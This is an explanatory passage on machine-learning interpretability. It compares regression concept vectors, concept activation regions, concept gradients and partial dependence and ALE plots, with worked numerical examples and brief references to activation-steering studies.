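One remedy is to average the slopes along a path from a baseline to the image's activations, as integrated gradients do. In the second example, a path from t = 0 to t = 3 recovers the full increase of 12 in the log-odds. The result depends on the baseline, because a path that starts at t = 1.5 gives zero again. The analyst can also move the activations back along the vector and recompute the output. Both remedies may involve activations that no real image produces.

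### Concepts that occupy a region

The relation between the activations and the concept may also be nonlinear. Suppose the concept measure is the square of one activation, and its values for four images are 4, 1, 1 and 4 because the activations are −2, −1, 1 and 2. The best-fitting line is flat and R² is zero, although the activation determines the concept measure exactly.

*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) describes a similar problem for yes-or-no concepts. A layer might place tigers near (0, 0), zebras near (1, 1), lions near (1, 0) and cows near (0, 1). A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, so the network can classify all four. But no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones, because each group occupies opposite corners of a square.

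Their method describes the concept by a region instead of a direction:

1. Collect equal numbers of examples with and without the concept (200 of each in their main experiments) and record their activations.
2. Choose a measure of closeness, called a kernel, that is near 1 for similar activations and near 0 for distant ones.
3. At any point, subtract the average closeness to the examples without the concept from the average closeness to those with it. A positive result means that examples with the concept are more common nearby.
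4. Train a support vector classifier with the same kernel to draw the boundary of the region. This needs only some of the examples, which makes it faster than step 3 on large sets.
5. Calculate the TCAR score of a class, which is the share of its images that fall inside the region.

With the kernel exp(−2 × squared distance), a tiger at (0, 0) has a closeness of 1 to itself and 0.02 to the zebra, so its average closeness to the two striped animals is 0.51. Its closeness to the lion and the cow is 0.14 each. The difference is +0.37, so the tiger counts as striped. The same calculation gives −0.37 for the lion.

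Crabbé and van der Schaar tested TCAR on networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds. They correlated the TCAR and TCAV scores with the share of each class that has the concept, according to human labels. The correlation was 0.86 with TCAR and 0.52 with TCAV for birds, 1.00 and 0.60 for digits, and 0.99 and 0.74 for heartbeats.

This comparison favours TCAR because TCAR estimates the share of images that have a concept, while TCAV concerns the concept's effect on the output. If every tumour patch had dark stain, TCAR for dark stain could be 1 even in a network whose output ignored stain. Replacing the vector with a region therefore loses the slope, which gives the direction of the effect.

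It also loses the scale of a continuous measure. In a model of deaths from prostate cancer, Crabbé and van der Schaar treated the five grades of the disease as five separate concepts. The regions were 90 to 100 per cent accurate, and higher grades overlapped more with predicted deaths. An analyst would have to divide nucleus area into bands in the same way, which would bring back the arbitrary cut-offs that RCVs were designed to avoid.

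### Concept gradients

*Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) keeps the slope but lets the direction change from image to image. This suits continuous measures, so it is the more natural extension of an RCV.

1. Train a second model g to predict the concept measure from the layer's activations. It can be nonlinear, and for image networks Bai and colleagues make it by retraining some of the original network's layers.
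2. For one image, compute the gradient of the network's output, ∇f, and the gradient of the concept model, ∇g.
3. Calculate

concept gradient = (∇g · ∇f) / (length of ∇g)².

The result estimates how much the output changes per unit of the concept near that image. If g is a linear regression, ∇g is its weight vector and the formula gives the change per unit derived earlier for RCVs. In the example with the measure a², suppose the output is 3a². At a = 2 the gradient of the measure is 4 and the gradient of the output is 12, so the concept gradient is 48/16 = 3. At a = −1 the gradients are −2 and −6, which again gives 3, the correct effect that the linear regression failed to find.

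Bai and colleagues compared concept gradients with linear concept vectors on a problem with a known answer. The two concepts were sine curves of two inputs, and the target was 0.36 times the first concept plus 0.23 times the second, so the correct effects were 0.36 and 0.23 for every input. The mean squared error was 0.0036 for concept gradients and between 0.035 and 0.066 for linear concept vectors, depending on the layer. The concepts are continuous, so this result is more relevant to RCVs than most tests of CAVs are. However, part of the linear vectors' error may come from the units, because their scores were slopes per unit of distance in activation space, while the correct answers were per unit of the concept.

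Concept gradients require a second trained model and don't provide a single direction that someone could inspect, compare between datasets or use to edit activations. The concept model can also predict well and still have unreliable gradients. Where the concept barely changes with the activations, ∇g is close to zero, and dividing by its squared length magnifies small errors. The method also doesn't remove distractors. In the example with area and stain, it gives larger nuclei an effect of −0.5 on an output that depends only on stain, as the RCV does. Saturation remains a problem too, because a concept gradient is still a slope at one point.

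Before training a full concept model, an analyst can compare a linear and a simple nonlinear regression on the same activations. If the nonlinear regression hardly improves R² on held-out images, a concept gradient is unlikely to add much to the RCV.

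## The two methods applied to the same model

Analysts usually draw PDPs for models of tabular data and fit RCVs in image networks, which makes the results hard to compare. But an analyst can also fit an RCV in a model's input space, with one of the input features as the concept. Both methods then describe how the same model responds to the same variable.

### Two averages of one slope

Let ∂f/∂x₁ be the slope of the prediction when x₁ changes and the other features stay fixed. A PDP averages predictions, and the slope of an average is the average of the slopes. For a smooth model,

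slope of the PDP at x₁ = E[∂f/∂x₁ (x₁, X_C)],

where the other features X_C follow their marginal distribution. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018) derive this in *Model Interpretation* and show that an ALE plot adds up the same slopes, averaged over the conditional distribution instead.

The RCV comes from regressing x₁ on all the inputs, including x₁ itself. Least squares gives x₁ a weight of 1 and every other feature a weight of 0, however strongly they correlate, unless x₁ is exactly a weighted sum of the others. The RCV is then (1, 0, …, 0), the sensitivity of a row is ∂f/∂x₁ at that row, and

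mean sensitivity = E[∂f/∂x₁ (X₁, X_C)],

where X₁ and X_C come from the same row. So the PDP combines each value of x₁ with the other features of every row, while the mean sensitivity uses only combinations that occur.

In a linear model, ∂f/∂x₁ equals the coefficient β₁ at every point, so the PDP is a line with slope β₁ and the mean sensitivity is β₁. For the school grades regression, both methods give 0.77.

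This agreement requires fitting the RCV by least squares without a penalty. For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and the RCV is fitted with a ridge penalty λ equal to the number of rows. The RCV for x₁ is then about (0.80, 0.60), so a model that uses only x₂ has a sensitivity of 0.60 to "x₁".

For nonlinear models, the PDP's slope must be averaged over the values of x₁ in the data before comparing it with the mean sensitivity. This average slope equals the mean sensitivity if the model is additive or if x₁ is independent of the other features. The average slope of the ALE curve equals the mean sensitivity in every smooth model, because averaging the conditional mean sensitivities over x₁ gives the overall mean.

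Even when the two methods give matching numbers, the mean sensitivity does not show the shape of the partial dependence curve. For example, if f = x₁² and x₁ is standard normal, the PDP is a parabola, but the sensitivities are 2x₁, which average to zero.

### A flat curve and a positive score

The methods disagree for f = x₁²x₂, where both features are standard normal with nonzero correlation ρ. The partial dependence on x₁ is x₁² times the average of x₂, which is zero, so the PDP is flat. The sensitivity of a row to x₁ is 2x₁x₂, and the average of x₁x₂ is ρ, so the mean sensitivity is 2ρ.

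With ρ = 0.9, that is 1.8. A row's sensitivity is positive when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, which is true of 86 per cent of the rows, so the TCAV score is 0.86. The PDP pairs every x₁ with positive and negative values of x₂ equally often, so the effects cancel.

Among rows with a given x₁, x₂ averages ρx₁, so the ALE curve has slope 2ρx₁² and height (2/3)ρx₁³. Since x₁² averages 1, the average slope is 2ρ, which equals the mean sensitivity.

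None of these summaries describes how a single row's prediction changes when x₁ changes by a large amount. Moving x₁ from −2 to 2 with x₂ fixed does not change the prediction, because x₁² is 4 at both ends. But the ALE curve rises by 9.6 between the same two points, and multiplying the mean sensitivity by the distance gives an increase of 7.2.

If the analyst replaces the RCV with the activation pattern, which is (1, ρ) here, the average slope becomes 3ρ, the same as that of the M plot, ρx₁³. Liu, Chen and colleagues explain that the M plot is steeper than the ALE plot because it also includes each other feature's slope, multiplied by the rate at which that feature changes with x₁. In this example, that rate is ρ, the pattern's second entry. The RCV is the correct choice here, as it was in the earlier case of two correlated concepts.

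These results are for an exact formula, and a trained model adds its own errors. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a neural network on 100,000 rows in which x₄ nearly copied x₂, and x₅ nearly copied x₃ with the sign reversed. The correct PDPs for x₄ and x₅ were flat, but neither of the network's was, even though its R² on new data was 0.988 out of a possible 0.989. The researchers attribute this to extrapolation. Computing the mean sensitivity would not require predictions far from the data. But with correlations of about 0.985, even a small change in one feature alone leads away from the data, so the network's slopes may also be unreliable.

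### A dependence curve for a concept

Graziani and colleagues motivate their method with questions such as how a decision would change if the nuclei appeared larger. A sensitivity covers only slightly larger nuclei. For bigger changes, an analyst can combine the two methods and draw a dependence curve along the RCV:

D(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ h(aᵢ + t·v),

where aᵢ is the list of activations for image i, v is the RCV and h is the part of the network after the chosen layer. The steps are:

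1. Run n images through the network and record their activations at the chosen layer.
2. Choose a grid of values for t, with zero in the middle.
3. For each t, add t·v to the activations of every image and run the remaining layers.
4. Average the n outputs and plot the average against t.

At t = 0, the curve's height is the network's average prediction and its slope is the mean sensitivity. Multiplying t by the length of the unnormalized regression weight vector converts the horizontal axis into units of the concept.

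The curve can show an effect that the score misses. In the earlier saturation example, the curve is almost flat at t = 0 but falls steeply once the analyst removes enough of the concept. Drawing one curve per image, as in an ICE plot, also shows whether rising and falling responses cancel out.

Researchers who steer language models by adding vectors to the activations already draw similar curves. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) plots the average output at seven multiples of a vector, from −1.5 to 1.5, and uses the slope of the best-fitting line as a score. It also reports the share of examples for which the output moves in the wrong direction.

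A single slope can summarize some response curves but not others. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), straight lines fit one Llama model's response curves well for all five moral concepts (R² ≥ 0.90). In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), the response was not proportional to the size of the shift, so any comparison of slopes depends on the shift size chosen.

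### Shifting and overwriting

The concept curve shifts every image by the same amount, whereas a PDP sets a feature to the same value in every row. *Automated Dependence Plots* (Inouye, Liu and colleagues, 2019) defines the shifted curve for any direction and treats the PDP as the special case where the direction is a single feature. Under Friedman's definition of the PDP, however, the two curves differ. For f = x₁²x₂, shifting x₁ by t gives an average prediction of 2ρt, a rising line, while setting x₁ to t in every row gives the flat PDP.

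An analyst who wants the equivalent of a PDP can replace aᵢ + t·v with

aᵢ + (s − aᵢ · v)v,

which moves every image to the same position s along the RCV. With v = (1, 0, …, 0), this is exactly the PDP. Shifting is usually the safer choice, because small shifts keep every image close to its real activations, while overwriting can move some images a long way at any s.

### How far the activations can move

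A large shift can produce activations that no image would, even if each position along the RCV is common on its own. For example, if two activations have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, a shift of 2 along the first moves an image from (−1, −1) to (1, −1). A value of 1 is ordinary for the first activation, but it is more than four standard deviations above the average for images whose second activation is −1, so the later layers have to extrapolate.

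In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the same steering coefficients produced steps about 2.5 times as large at layer 24 of a language model as at layer 22, because the steps scaled with the length of the activations. The paper attributes a collapse in the output's coherence at layer 24 to these larger steps. It therefore makes sense to measure t in standard deviations of the real activations along the vector, separately for each layer.

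Inouye and colleagues also suggest estimating the density of the data and ending the curve where the density falls below a threshold. They use a multivariate normal distribution for the estimate. In a layer with more activations than images, the analyst would first have to reduce the number of dimensions.

Moving activations along a straight line may itself be the problem. *Curveball Steering* (2026) examined eight concepts in a small Llama model and found that the direction associated with a concept varied across regions of activation space. A single vector may therefore suit some inputs but move others away from realistic activations.

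### Curves along other directions

No published study appears to draw this curve for an RCV in the network it explains, so the construction follows from the definitions rather than established practice. The closest example is Heinzerling and Inui's *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024). They predicted numbers such as birth years from a Llama model's activations using partial least squares, a form of regression that looks for directions that vary with the target. They then shifted the activations of 100 new people or places along each direction, kept the shifts within the range seen in the training examples, and plotted the average answer.

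The regression's fit was a poor predictor of how consistently the curves rose or fell. Elevation had the worst fit, with an R² of 0.43, but the rank correlation between shifts along its direction and the model's answers was 0.88. Longitude had an R² of at least 0.79 but a rank correlation of only 0.55.

Individual curves had jumps and plateaus. As the shift increased, the model's answer for the population of the German town of Zittau went from 40,000 to 1.3 billion, roughly the population of China, and then to 7.5 billion, roughly that of the world. Shifts along the birth year direction also changed the answers about years of death, with a correlation of 0.68, though some link is reasonable because lifespans are limited. The regression target was the model's own answer, whereas an RCV uses a measurement made independently of the network.

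In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) fitted regressions much like RCVs, but in an image generator rather than in the two gender classifiers they tested. They asked people to rate 5,000 computer-generated faces on attributes such as skin colour and hair length, then regressed the ratings on the generator's internal numbers. They moved along the resulting directions to produce new faces, which they gave to the classifiers.

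This approach is useful because people can look at the altered images. Shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine, so the researchers adjusted each direction so that moving along it would not change the regressions' predictions for the other attributes. They also had people rate the new faces and used those ratings in the analysis.

In photographs of members of parliament, the classifiers made more errors on dark-skinned women. In the generated faces, skin tone had no consistent effect, but errors on women increased when their hair was shorter. Hair length and skin tone were correlated in the photographs, so comparing groups mixed the effects of the two, much as an M plot does.

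Other researchers apply the PDP formula directly to a network's internal numbers. In *Using Deep Learning for Robust Classification of Fast Radio Bursts*, Arni, Blanco and Prabhu (2025) compressed the measurements of each of 570 radio signals from space into 16 numbers and predicted whether each source repeats. Varying one of these numbers from −3 to 3 changed the average predicted probability by up to 0.19. Training had pushed the 16 numbers towards independent, bell-shaped distributions, which makes the PDP's artificial combinations more realistic than they would be in an ordinary layer. But the numbers had no names, so the researchers had to interpret them through their correlations with the measurements.

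In tabular data, the counterpart of a concept direction is a weighted sum of features, such as a principal component. In Brenning's rock glacier data, ALE plots along three principal components covered 71.6 per cent of the variation in the features. The same method works for any path through the data, such as a line between the centres of two clusters.

*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) avoids converting components back into features. It copies one row's values for a group of features into every row, averages the predictions and plots that average against the weighted sum of the copied values. The values within the group always come from a real row, but they may not fit the values of the features outside the group. The plot is a scatter of points instead of a curve because rows with the same weighted sum can have different average predictions.

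### Choosing a method

| | PDP | RCV |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Predictions only | Activations and gradients |
| Data | Rows of features | Inputs to explain, plus examples with a measured concept |
| Output | A curve in units of the prediction | A direction, its R² and a slope for each input |
| Computation | K · n predictions for K grid points | One regression per concept and n backward passes |
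| Checks to run first | Correlations between features, ICE curves, ALE plot | Held-out R², random targets, other layers, correlated concepts, activation pattern |

The gradients do not depend on the concept, so an analyst can reuse them for other concepts and repeated regressions. A concept curve requires K · n runs of the layers after the chosen one, which is less computation than a PDP with the same grid requires if the layer is near the output.

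Measuring the concept may cost more than the computation. Balakrishnan and colleagues collected about 520,000 ratings at 1.2 cents each, for a total of roughly $6,200. A PDP has no such cost because its feature is already a column in the table.

PDPs therefore suit tables of measured features, and RCVs suit images. Some networks take both kinds of input. If a network predicts a patient's prognosis from a tissue image and the patient's age, for example, an analyst could draw a PDP for age and fit an RCV for nucleus area.
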